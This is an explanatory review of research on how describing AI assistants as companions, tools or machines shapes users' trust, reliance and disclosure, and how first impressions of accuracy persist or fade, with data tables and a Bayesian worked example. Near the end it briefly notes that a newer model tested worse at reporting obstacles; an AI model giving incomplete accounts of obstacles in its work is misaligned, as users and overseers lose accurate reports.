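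## What changes when an assistant is introduced as a companion?

People treated computers as company long before any were sold as companions. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that picked out keywords in what a person typed and replied with a question or a stock phrase. Some users confided in it anyway. Researchers still call it the "ELIZA effect" when people see understanding in a program that has none. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) notes that some critics use the term to dismiss users who report a "true connection" with a chatbot.

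In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people apply social rules even to ordinary computers. Participants were polite to the machines, returned favours, and applied gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices. People may do this automatically, without believing that a computer has feelings, so someone who thanks a chatbot or calls it a friend may still check its facts.

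*Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* argues that a chatbot's role, such as "friend" or "servant", brings to mind the behaviour people expect in human relationships of that kind. If so, a maker who advertises "the AI companion who cares", as Replika's website has done, influences which social rules people apply to the chatbot. But presenting a program as a companion is a claim about its intentions and feelings, and people could accept that claim without trusting its answers any more.

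### One chatbot, three motives

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked 310 people to try a mental-health chatbot and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Each person read one of three statements about the chatbot's motives, then talked to it for up to half an hour. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot Influence What It Says*, one group read that the chatbot was an ordinary text-completion program with no motives, another that its makers had trained it to have empathy, and the third that it was manipulative and would act nice to sell a service. About half of each group talked to GPT-3, an early large language model, and the rest talked to a version of ELIZA.

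People were more likely to believe a flattering description of the chatbot than an unflattering one. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told the chatbot was caring believed it, compared with 79% of those told it had no motives and 44% of those told it was manipulative. The 88% probably describes only the GPT-3 users, since the average ratings imply that only about one in ten of ELIZA's users thought it was caring. Liu suggests that the negative description made people form their own opinion, because telling people to be suspicious may also make them doubt the description itself.

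The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement people read | Chatbot | Trustworthy | Empathetic | Gives effective mental-health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No motives | GPT-3 | 4.59 | 4.15 | 3.65 |
| Caring | GPT-3 | 5.13 | 5.24 | 4.52 |
| Manipulative | GPT-3 | 3.81 | 3.88 | 3.58 |
| No motives | ELIZA | 1.88 | 1.49 | 1.24 |
| Caring | ELIZA | 1.83 | 1.96 | 1.26 |
| Manipulative | ELIZA | 2.02 | 1.62 | 1.09 |

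With GPT-3, the caring statement raised all three ratings. People who read the manipulative statement trusted the chatbot less than people who read that it had no motives, but they rated its advice almost as highly for effectiveness. They apparently judged the chatbot's intentions separately from the quality of its advice. Ratings of how helpful the chatbot was in general and how human it seemed did not differ significantly between the groups.

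People who read the caring statement were also the most likely to agree that the statement had influenced them (4.57 out of 7, against 3.61 in the "no motives" group), so knowing about the influence evidently did not cancel it out.

This experiment did not test whether people would accept correct answers and reject incorrect ones. MIT News reports the concern that a flattering description could lead people to follow incorrect advice. Better ratings for the advice make this prediction plausible, but participants were reviewing a service for an imaginary friend, and a person in real distress might be more trusting or more careful.

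### How a belief can change the conversation

A description can also affect a chatbot's replies, even when the software is identical. A user who believes a description of the chatbot as caring may write to it in a friendly, open way. A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, so a friendly message makes a friendly reply more likely. The user may take that reply as evidence that the chatbot cares, and write back in a way that is at least as friendly. A suspicious user may write curtly, get a colder reply and feel that the suspicion was justified.

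Pataranutaporn and colleagues looked for this feedback loop by using two standard programs to score how positive or negative each message was. Among GPT-3 users who thought the chatbot was manipulative, both programs showed the users' messages and the chatbot's replies becoming more negative as the conversation went on. The decline was small, less than 0.1 over 40 messages on a scale from −1 to 1.

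The evidence for an upward loop, in which the user and the chatbot make each other steadily warmer, is much weaker. Among people who thought GPT-3 was caring, the chatbot's replies became slightly more positive according to one program (p = 0.039), but the increase measured by the other was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Neither program showed the users' own messages becoming more positive. These users may have been friendlier from the start, but their messages don't show the upward loop described in the press.

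The researchers also grouped these conversations by the motive people attributed to the chatbot afterwards, rather than by the statement they had read. A conversation that went badly could have convinced someone that the chatbot was manipulative. The downward trend is therefore consistent with a feedback loop but doesn't prove that the introduction started one.

Conversations with ELIZA showed no trend in tone, whether people thought it was caring or manipulative. ELIZA responds to particular words with set phrases, so its replies are unlikely to reflect a user's friendliness. The description also had almost no effect on how people rated ELIZA, probably because its faults were so obvious. All three groups gave it more than 6 out of 7 for being repetitive and for saying things that made no sense.

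Today's chatbots are much more fluent than GPT-3 was in 2023, so a flattering description could be even easier to believe. But the downward loop may have weakened, because makers now train chatbots to stay polite when users are rude.

### Machines, tools and companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues compared presenting language models as companions with presenting them as machines or tools and, in a second study, also measured reliance. They made three videos, each under five minutes long, with the same narrator and much of the same content. The machine video explained how the models predict the next word. The tool video gave tips on writing requests. The companion video compared talking to the models with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you" and called them "social and intelligent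 beings".

In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 Americans with little knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or none. Participants then rated how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). The companion group gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so the video also raised ratings of capacities it had not mentioned.

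The companion video raised ratings for cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, from 4.47 to 5.00. This is not very surprising, because the video also said that language models "develop world knowledge" and understand people. Ratings for emotional capacities rose by the same amount, from 1.62 to 2.15, but stayed near the bottom of the scale. Even after watching a video about a caring friend, most people still didn't believe that a language model has much of an emotional life. Ratings for bodily capacities did not change.

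People who watched the tool video trusted the models' output more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 versus 4.31), and the other two groups were in between. The tool and machine videos also made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted.

Companion framing may not itself reduce trust, because two other differences between the videos could each have affected the answer to a single trust question asked a few minutes later. The tool video explained how to get better answers, which is a good reason to expect them. It also ended by stressing the importance of knowing how to get "reliable information", while the companion video ended with the importance of knowing "when we can trust them".

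Nine months after the first study, Chen and colleagues recruited another 604 people who used language models rarely or occasionally. Most watched one of the same videos, and all answered eight hard questions with two options each, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", an invented AI system. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves, for example by saying that divers can visit a sunken city and then that the government has banned diving there.

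The video made no significant difference to how often people agreed with Theta.

| Video | Agreement with Theta's answers |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

These figures show how often people accepted Theta's answers, right or wrong, so they don't measure over-reliance. Across all four groups, people agreed with about 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones. They could rarely tell which were which, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people couldn't answer. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the companion video specifically increased agreement with wrong answers. However, if the video had made people more trusting, it should also have raised overall agreement, since they could rarely spot mistakes. Overall agreement did not noticeably rise.

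Contradictions reduced people's agreement with the assistant more than errors did. People agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the contradictory ones. Only the machine video widened this gap, with agreement falling to 57% for contradictory answers. The companion video did not make people less alert to contradictions.

Neither result means that people judged the facts better. Half of the contradictory answers were right, so people who rejected more of them were not necessarily more accurate. Overall accuracy was 45% for both kinds of answer, slightly worse than chance. Users who notice a contradiction know that something is wrong with the answer, but they may not know which half to believe.

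The companion video changed beliefs in the second study too, but working with the chatbot could weaken part of the change. Among people who watched the video, those who rated the models after working with Theta gave them lower cognitive scores than those who rated them before (5.41 against 5.83). Emotional scores did not fall in the same way. A trivia quiz gives people evidence about whether a chatbot reasons well but very little about whether it has feelings, so a belief in a chatbot's emotions may be harder to correct through ordinary use.

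The setting probably made a null result more likely for the companion videos. They described language models in general, not Theta, and Theta never behaved like a friend. The questions were impersonal, such as one about the speed of digestion, and nothing depended on the answers. Believing that a chatbot cares gives a person no obvious reason to trust it more on questions like these.

### Intelligence, feelings and advice

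Chen and colleagues found that people who credited language models with more cognitive ability agreed with Theta more often, but those who credited them with more emotion did not. This may help explain why companion framing changed beliefs without changing agreement.

The correlation between agreeing and ratings of cognitive ability is too weak for the video to have made much difference by raising those ratings. Each extra point on the seven-point scale went with about 18% higher odds of agreeing, and the companion video had raised cognitive ratings by about half a point in the first study. Even if the correlation is entirely causal, a half-point increase would move a person who agrees 75% of the time to just under 77%. The experiment couldn't reliably detect such a small change, so it rules out a large effect of companion framing on this task but not a slight one.

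Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, studied the same distinction more closely. In the summer of 2024 they asked 410 Americans 40 questions about which of two countries has the larger or smaller population. After answering each question, participants saw what they thought was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had answered the questions earlier. It was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were, so following it did not improve their accuracy on average.

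Participants also rated ChatGPT on 20 mental states from 1 to 100. Statistically, the ratings formed two groups, one for intelligence (such as memory and planning) and one for experience (such as happiness and fear). The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. People who rated ChatGPT higher on intelligence were considerably more likely to switch to its answer when it differed from theirs, while those who rated it higher on experience were slightly less likely to switch.

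Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may think of an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and therefore less reliable on facts. People could sensibly infer the same about an upset human adviser. Alternatively, people who see feelings in a chatbot may also be more independent, or less interested in population figures. The researchers measured people's beliefs but did not change them, so the correlations can't show which explanation is right.

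The ratings of consciousness show especially clearly that reported trust can differ from behaviour. Participants who thought ChatGPT was more likely to be conscious said they trusted it more in general (r = 0.25), but they did not take its advice more often. That correlation was slightly negative (r = −0.10).

Trust ratings can still be useful. In the same experiment, how often people followed ChatGPT's advice on the task correlated more strongly with their trust in that advice (r = 0.58) than with their general trust (r = 0.41). A broad question about trust may measure goodwill towards a chatbot as well as confidence in its facts, and companion framing seems most likely to increase the goodwill.

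The results for companion apps are consistent with this. Participants who more often used products such as Replika and Character.AI rated ChatGPT as more conscious but took less of its advice on populations. These people chose to use the apps, so they may already have differed from others in many ways. Still, the result does not fit well with the idea that people who get used to treating AI as company become more gullible about everything it tells them.

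### Human-like words in a product description

Makers can make software sound human by introducing it as a companion, but also by writing that it "knows", "decides" or "tells" people things. Critics have argued that such language leads the public to trust AI too much. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim with 954 people and 16 invented products, including personal assistants, drones and a legal adviser.

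The researchers wrote two short descriptions of each product, one human-like and one plain. For example, the plain descriptions replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching" and "neural networks" with "weighted networks". Participants saw pairs of products of the same type, one described in human-like terms and the other plainly, and chose which product they would trust more for their own use or which would give its users better output. The researchers randomly chose which product in each pair got the human-like description.

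People chose the product with the human-like description 51% of the time on both questions. This was not significantly different from an even split, and with nearly 5,000 choices on each question, a strong general preference would have been hard to miss.

Personal assistants were a partial exception. When people chose an assistant for themselves, they preferred the human-like description 56% of the time, and the preference appeared in both rounds of the study. But when asked which assistant would produce better output, they again split about 51 to 49. Human-like wording may make an assistant slightly more appealing to have around without persuading people that it does better work. With eight product types and several ways of dividing the data, a few exceptions could also be due to chance. For drones, people preferred the plain description in the first round but not in the second.

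The plain wording also misled some participants. One, who chose an email assistant powered by "automatic pattern matching", wrote that they would trust it with their data "more than any AI". Another thought a legal program without neural networks would be more accurate, although the researchers had only changed the term. A maker who avoids human-like language may therefore reassure people who distrust AI by hiding that they are using it.

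A forced choice is a seriously limited measure of trust because it shows which of two products people prefer, not whether they trust both too much or neither at all. Several participants said they had picked the lesser of two evils, often the product that would do less harm if it failed. Nobody used the products, and the descriptions were mostly about thinking and acting, not caring. Inie and colleagues provide good evidence against the idea that any human-like word increases trust, but calling a product a "companion" promises something more specific than saying it "decides".

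Another experiment casts some doubt on how easily descriptions change beliefs about an AI's mind. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 people news stories that described language models in either human-like or computational terms, and found no effect on the mental capacities people attributed to them. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues, who found an effect that held across two separate samples. The companion video was probably a stronger intervention because it said outright that language models show empathy, included a picture of a robot, and held people's attention for several minutes. Most launch announcements are closer in length to a news story.

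### One path to over-reliance, or several?

When researchers separately measure different kinds of belief about an assistant and different kinds of trust in it, one often changes without the others. A common account of anthropomorphism combines them into a single sequence, in which a human-like introduction makes people see a mind in the assistant, this makes them trust it, and trust makes them accept its mistakes. Each step has some support, but the evidence concerns different kinds of belief and trust.

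Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, analysed more than 2,000 interactions between people and language models. Warmth predicted both how human-like a model seemed and how much people trusted it. Competence predicted trust, but not how human-like the model seemed. A maker can therefore encourage people to trust an assistant by making it seem capable, without presenting it as a friend.

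People can also come to see technology as more empathetic without trusting it more. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, people rated technology as much more empathetic after five days of friendly chats with an AI than after keeping a journal (67.8 against 51.6), but their trust in chatbots was almost the same after both. The researchers varied what people did, not how they introduced the chatbot, but the result is another reason not to treat perceived empathy as a substitute for trust.

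Trust in a chatbot's competence seems to influence people's decisions more than the chatbot's warmth does. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a warm manner had no significant effect on whether people changed a decision after talking to a chatbot, but trust in its competence predicted that they would. This agrees with Colombatto and colleagues' findings about intelligence and experience, although the tasks differed.

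Two results already described seem to point the other way. People sent more money to an AI when they read that it wanted the best for them, and health workers in Rajasthan accepted almost all of a friendly chatbot's mistakes. The type of risk can explain the first result. A player who sends money to an AI mainly needs to know whether it will be selfish, so a claim about its intentions is relevant. Someone who asks about the population of Colombia instead risks getting a wrong answer, which goodwill doesn't prevent. In Rajasthan, the advice also seemed to come from a colleague, which gave users a practical reason to accept it.

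Introducing an assistant as a companion therefore seems to have several separate effects. It can make the assistant seem better-intentioned, which should matter most when people fear manipulation or have to share something private. It can make the assistant seem more intelligent, which may slightly increase how much people rely on it for facts. It can also change the tone of the conversation. Any of these effects could lead to over-reliance, but evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

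An introduction may affect what people reveal about themselves more than which facts they accept. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment by Guy Laban in which 22 adults talked to two chatbots that used the same language. They disclosed more to the one introduced as a human. That introduction was false, and a "companion" that people know to be software may not have the same effect. But disclosure is also a form of reliance, because a person who confides in an assistant depends on it and the company behind it to handle the information well. Counting the wrong answers people accept would not measure this kind of reliance.

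An assistant's manner can also change what a role label implies. *Cheery companions or serious assistants?* reports an experiment with 51 older people and a robot in a retirement-home setting. The researchers varied whether the robot was a companion or an assistant, and whether it was playful or serious. "Assistant" robots seemed more intelligent and socially attractive when they were playful. A designer might therefore make an assistant seem more capable by giving it a playful manner, without calling it a companion.

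None of the experiments described here randomly chose which users were told that an assistant was a companion and then measured emotional dependence. Some people use chatbots for purposes other than the advertised one. *She’s Like a Person but Better* (2025) describes people who used Replika, which its makers sell as a companion, to help with writing, and others who confided in ChatGPT. Some participants were deeply attached to a chatbot while denying that it was sentient or deserved rights, so their attachment did not depend on mistaking it for a person.

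## How long does a first impression of an AI system last?

People form a first impression of an assistant in two steps. Before they use it, they get an idea of it from how it was introduced at launch and from whatever else they have heard. Then they see its first few answers. Nearly all the research on how long first impressions last is about these early answers. Researchers give everyone the same description of a system, vary when it makes its mistakes, and check whether people who saw the mistakes early still treat it differently later.

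These results may not apply to how a system is described at launch. An early mistake is direct evidence of how well a system works, whereas people can dismiss a description as advertising. Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, cite a study by Yin and others in which a stated accuracy figure affected people's trust regardless of the system's actual accuracy. But Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, describe experiments in which people who read that a statistical model was right 77% of the time still generally preferred their gut feeling.

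Most of the experiments on descriptions discussed above lasted a single session. Overselling a chatbot and showing people the companion video both affected opinions less once people had used a chatbot, but neither study can show whether the remaining effect would have lasted until the following week.

An introduction could also have a lasting effect by influencing what people try first. Someone who reads that an assistant is an expert might start with a hard legal question, see it fail and become cautious, while someone who expects a bit of fun might start by asking for jokes, as most of the Siri users did, and see it succeed. These early experiences could then affect how they use the assistant long after they have forgotten the introduction. This is speculative, but it is one reason research on early mistakes matters for how assistants are introduced.

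### Early successes and early failures

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020), 111 people looked at 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, each with a name that supposedly came from an image-recognition system. Half of the participants had studied entomology, and the rest knew little or nothing about insects. Nineteen names were right and 21 were wrong. About half the participants saw all the right names first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. Everyone rated their trust in the system after every five photographs.

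The order affected only the people who knew about insects. Those who saw the right names first began with high trust and lowered it as mistakes appeared. Those who saw the wrong names first began with low trust and raised it only slightly when the system started getting everything right. One of them noticed that the system "got much better towards the end" but no longer trusted it by then. Novices trusted the system and overestimated its accuracy whichever names they saw first, presumably because they couldn't tell which names were wrong.

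The experts' lasting caution may have been justified, because the system was wrong more than half the time. It may also have been weaker by the end than the average ratings suggest. In a questionnaire after the last picture, order had no significant effect on trust across all participants (p = 0.055). However, experts who had seen the right names first still estimated the system's overall accuracy to be higher, even though both groups had seen the same 40 answers.

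Early successes can also lead people to make more mistakes. Nourani and colleagues had 110 students use a video search tool to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as a limit on how many days a week they could use pineapple. The tool recognised some things well, including carrots, and others badly, including pineapples. Students who began with rules the tool handled well gave more wrong answers overall than those who began with rules it handled badly. But the students who saw its weaknesses first underestimated its ability to recognise the things it was good at.

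The researchers plausibly attribute the extra mistakes to over-reliance, but they counted wrong answers about the rules, not how often students accepted wrong search results. Students who had the easy rules first were also more tired when they reached the difficult ones. The task took about 20 minutes, as did the whole insect study, so both experiments showed effects lasting only until the end of a short session.

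*When Algorithms Err* (Kim, Yang and Zhang, 2023) compared how people responded to a serious error by a predictive algorithm when they had just started using it and after extended use. The early error caused a large and persistent fall in reliance, while the late one had a smaller, temporary effect. But the timing made no significant difference when people had more control over how they used the predictions. Chatbot users have a lot of control, since they can keep part of an answer or rephrase the question. A chatbot's early mistakes may therefore do less lasting damage than those of a system whose output people have to accept or reject as a whole.

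### Three sessions in a week

Tolmeijer and colleagues tested whether a first impression lasts for several days. In each of three sessions, two days apart, 201 people did two searches for homes for imaginary tenants. Only one of the 12 homes on the website met all of a tenant's requirements, and finding it earned a bonus of 25 pence. People could search by hand or ask an "intelligent system" for a suggestion. Within a session, the system's suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the eight possible sequences of correct and wrong sessions.

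People who had only one good session out of three reported more trust on average if it came first than if it came last (p = 0.013). When it came last, average trust was no higher than with three bad sessions (p = 0.96). But these averages cover all three sessions, and a good first session can raise all three trust ratings, while a good last session can raise only the final one. The comparison would therefore favour early success even if people gave each session equal weight.

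When people had two good sessions, the order of the sessions made no significant difference. People who had a bad first session followed by two good ones trusted the system more after each good one. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that these participants may have thought the system was learning.

The researchers also recorded how often people submitted a suggestion after looking at it. The table pools their third-session figures by how the system performed in the first session.

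| Suggestions in the first session | Right suggestions submitted in the third | Wrong suggestions submitted in the third |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55 of 65 (85%) | 8 of 66 (12%) |
| Wrong | 43 of 65 (66%) | 4 of 48 (8%) |

People submitted few of the wrong suggestions however the first session went, probably because they could check each home against the tenant's requirements. But after a bad first session, they were less likely to submit correct suggestions four days later. The second session made almost no difference: people submitted 75% of correct suggestions after a good one and 76% after a bad one. The early failure here seems to have led to under-reliance but did little to prevent over-reliance.

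This comparison is only suggestive. Tolmeijer and colleagues did not test it statistically, and many people appear in the table twice because each session had two searches. Some people who did not submit a correct suggestion may have found the same home by hand.

People can also stop looking at a system's suggestions, and they would then miss any improvement. Among those who received only wrong suggestions, 54% looked at the system's suggestion in the first search and 29% in the last.

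### Recent mistakes and recovery

Trust can recover quickly after an AI system makes a mistake. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people evaluated each of 14 legal cases before and after receiving advice from an algorithm. Trust fell significantly after both early and late errors, then recovered rapidly. Reliance on the advice fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. Early errors therefore did more damage than late ones, as in the experiments by Kim and colleagues.

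Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found that trust was lowest after late errors. They asked 364 people to imagine working with an AI to identify either military security risks or social media images harmful to children. The AI classified 14 images and either made no mistakes or flagged one harmless image as dangerous. Trust averaged 2.72 out of 5 after a serious mistake on the last image and 3.35 after a minor one. A serious late mistake lowered trust significantly only in the military version.

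Freel and colleagues' result is weaker evidence for the importance of recent errors than it first appears. People rated their trust only once, at the end. An early mistake was followed by 13 right answers, while a late one left no time for trust to recover. Even so, average trust was only 0.10 points lower after a late mistake (3.01) than after an early one (3.11) when serious and minor mistakes were combined. The significant differences listed in the paper do not include a direct comparison between serious early mistakes and serious late ones.

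Much of the apparent disagreement may come from when researchers measure trust. If a mistake lowers trust most just after people see it, a single rating at the end will make late mistakes look worse. Averaging ratings over the whole period will make early mistakes look worse, because they can affect more of the ratings. A fairer test would measure trust and reliance in each group after the same number of answers following the mistake.

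People may regain confidence in a system's answers before they trust the system itself again. In an experiment reported by PNNL (2025), an American national laboratory, a language model made a mistake on trivia questions. People's trust in the model recovered far more slowly than their ratings of how reliable its answers were, and some expressed lasting distrust even though the later answers were accurate. A person might therefore accept an answer that looks right from a model they still say they distrust.

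### A worked example

A simple model shows how long an introduction could affect a person's estimate of an assistant's accuracy. It uses Bayes' rule, which prescribes how far to change a belief in response to new evidence. We can represent the person's starting belief as a number of imaginary past answers, *a* right and *b* wrong, which statisticians write as Beta(*a*, *b*). If the person then sees *n* real answers, of which *r* appear to be right, Bayes' rule gives:

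estimated accuracy = (*a* + *r*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

The larger *a* + *b* is, the more evidence it takes to change the person's mind.

Suppose an expert introduction gives one user the belief Beta(18, 2), so she expects the assistant to be right 90% of the time and is fairly sure of it. A modest introduction gives another user Beta(2, 2), so he expects 50% but is very unsure of it. The assistant is actually right 70% of the time. The table shows their estimates if they notice every error and if they notice only half of them.

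| Answers seen | Expert introduction, all errors noticed | Modest introduction, all errors noticed | Expert introduction, half noticed | Modest introduction, half noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 200 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

If users notice every error, the introduction hardly matters after 200 answers. Someone who asks ten questions a day would get there in under three weeks, but someone who asks one legal question a month would take more than 16 years. The introduction's effect could therefore fade quickly for everyday tasks but last for rare ones, which are often more important.

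If the users notice only half the errors, the assistant seems to be right 85% of the time, because 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.85. Both users' estimates approach 85% and stay too high, however many answers they see. The modest introduction helps only briefly, since the user who received it already overestimates the assistant after 20 answers. The novices in the insect study were in a similar position and overestimated the system whichever answers they saw first.

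If groups given different introductions to an AI assistant have the same level of trust by the end of a long study, the effect of the introductions has worn off, but both groups may still trust the assistant too much.

### How far people change their minds

People seem to update their estimates of an AI assistant's accuracy more slowly than Bayes' rule prescribes. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people did three tasks with a simulated assistant, for a total of 7,200 trials. In each trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule prescribes.

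At that speed, the effect of the introductions in the worked example would last much longer. If each user adjusted their estimate half as much after every answer, the two estimates after 200 answers would be about 0.76 and 0.67, even if both users noticed every error. The gap would be nine percentage points instead of two.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) also found that people responded fairly weakly to evidence. The researchers showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. The tool failed one, three or five times. People then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams and win 50 cents each time it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

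A person who expected the same success rate as in the demonstration, and wanted only to maximise average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on the number of failures. Between one failure and five, that person's bid would have fallen by 20 cents, but actual bids fell by 6. People had good reasons to bid less than 45 cents even after an almost perfect demonstration. They had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have doubted that they could do this well, and some may have disliked gambling.

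The experiment also varied whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams. Failures on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI more than failures on hard ones, but did not lower their bids significantly more, except among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. After five failures on easy diagrams, these people bid about 9 cents less than people who followed AI more closely. This fits the Bayesian model, in which people with weaker starting beliefs respond more to what they see. But the researchers had not planned to analyze these groups, so the result needs repeating.

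### Beliefs that carry over to other tasks

General-purpose assistants are better at some jobs than others, so a first impression from one task can mislead people about the next. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people did three tasks in random order with an assistant that was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a trip and 90% when answering questions about pictures. People whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate three to four points higher.

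Some of this link could come from optimistic people who gave high estimates for everything. But when the researchers left the earlier estimates out of the analysis, the assistant's actual accuracy on one task also predicted people's starting estimates for the next. Since the order was random, this suggests that experience with one task influenced expectations of another.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since a person who knows nothing else about an assistant can reasonably take its success at one task as some evidence of how it will do at another. But the easiest tasks to try are often a poor guide to the important ones. An assistant that rewrites emails well may gain undeserved trust on legal citations, even if its maker has said nothing about law.

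People also had different expectations before they saw any answers. For each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation, people's starting estimates were about eight points higher. The same introduction may therefore leave one person too trusting and another too cautious.

### Following users for days and weeks

Longer studies of real assistants have mostly measured people's opinions of the assistant rather than how many of its wrong answers they accept. Trust often rises at first. *Authorship Drift* (2026) reports that when people wrote with a language model, their reported trust in it rose by 0.111 points per exchange on a seven-point scale, while their confidence in their own ability fell by 0.115. Biswas and colleagues found that people with less confidence in themselves handed over more decisions, even when they thought the assistant equally accurate. Reliance could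 therefore increase during use partly because people lose confidence in their own ability.

Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, followed 71 computer science students who used GitHub Copilot. The students rated their trust before and after an 80-minute class, and again after a 10-day project in which they added a feature to a large existing program. Average trust rose throughout, but after the project, students stressed that a competent programmer still had to check or correct Copilot's work. The project seems to have taught them Copilot's limits without making them distrust it overall.

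The class combined both kinds of first impression. The instructor explained how language models work and demonstrated Copilot's features, and the students tried a small task themselves. All the students attended the same class, so the study can't show how much of their trust came from the instructor's introduction.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some knew the person's answers to a survey, and some had no personal information. With every version, people came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful and felt closer to it. Repeated use explained these changes better than personalisation did.

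Opinions can rise like this even if people aren't learning how accurate an assistant is. Bad advice about a relationship may take months to cause trouble, and the user may never blame the chatbot for it. Growing familiarity could also hide the effect of an introduction. If everyone's ratings rise towards the top of the scale, two groups that began with different impressions will look more alike, even if they would still respond differently to bad advice from the chatbot.

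People's opinions of a chatbot can also fall over time. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a study, published by Croes and Antheunis in 2021, in which people had seven five-minute conversations with a chatbot over three weeks. They became less socially attracted to it and disclosed less about themselves, and by the end they did not see it as a friend. Chatbots were much worse at conversation in 2021, which may explain why these results differ from those of Akbulut and colleagues.

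Five days may also be too short for the novelty to wear off. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people's use of a generic chatbot for four weeks and cites earlier research suggesting that non-linear changes take at least that long to emerge. Enthusiasm that rises for a week and then fades would be one such change.

Over time, an assistant's behaviour may replace the first impression its maker gave. Akbulut and colleagues describe a longitudinal trial by Kirk and others in which a chatbot with access to earlier conversations seemed more like a friend and less like a tool. A maker could therefore introduce an assistant as a tool and later change how people see it by giving it memory.

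None of these studies randomly gave people different introductions and then followed them for weeks, so how long the effect of an introduction lasts in everyday use is still unknown. Surveys alone are unlikely to settle it, because people may not describe their own habits accurately. Some participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they checked everything a language model told them, but also described accepting its summaries uncritically.

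### Old impressions of improved assistants

In the worked example, the assistant's accuracy stays the same, but companies regularly replace the model behind a product. OpenAI, for example, went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 in about 15 months. A user may have been right to be careful with an early version, but that habit could now lead them to reject good answers from a much better one.

Suppose the user with the modest introduction has seen 200 answers and correctly estimates that the assistant is right 70% of the time. The maker then replaces the model with one that is right 95% of the time. If the user treats it as the same system and notices every error, his estimate is only about 75% after 50 more answers, and it takes more than 800 answers to reach 90%. If he treats it as a new system and starts again from Beta(2, 2), his estimate reaches 92% after 50 answers.

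A new name or version number could therefore improve calibration by showing people that their old experience may no longer apply. But if the new model is no better, the name could lead them to disregard a justified warning. Improvements can also be uneven. GPT-6.2 tested better than its predecessor on scientific work but worse on reporting obstacles, so users would be wrong to trust it more on everything because the version number had changed.

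Some people may never find out that an assistant has improved. Pareek and colleagues (2024) point out that greater accuracy often doesn't fully restore trust, and that it can help only if users can detect it. A person with no legal training who once received a made-up court case can't easily tell that a newer model makes up fewer. People who have stopped using an assistant don't see its new answers.

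*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a survey in which 89% of respondents expressed limited trust in AI-generated results, distrusted them or weren't sure. People who did not use generative AI trusted it least. Some may have been judging today's models by a bad experience with an old one, while others may never have started using AI because they distrusted it. One wrote, "My job relies on fact, therefore I have little use for AI." Limited trust can also be reasonable, because even a model that is right 95% of the time needs checking when a mistake could be serious.

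Researchers could test how much of this caution is out of date by asking people who gave up on a chatbot at least a year ago to judge answers from its current version. They could tell a random half that the model had changed, to see whether a new introduction can overcome an old impression. Some of the answers would need to be wrong, to check that the message didn't replace under-reliance with over-reliance.

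## What do driver-assistance names and court cases show about framing in real use?

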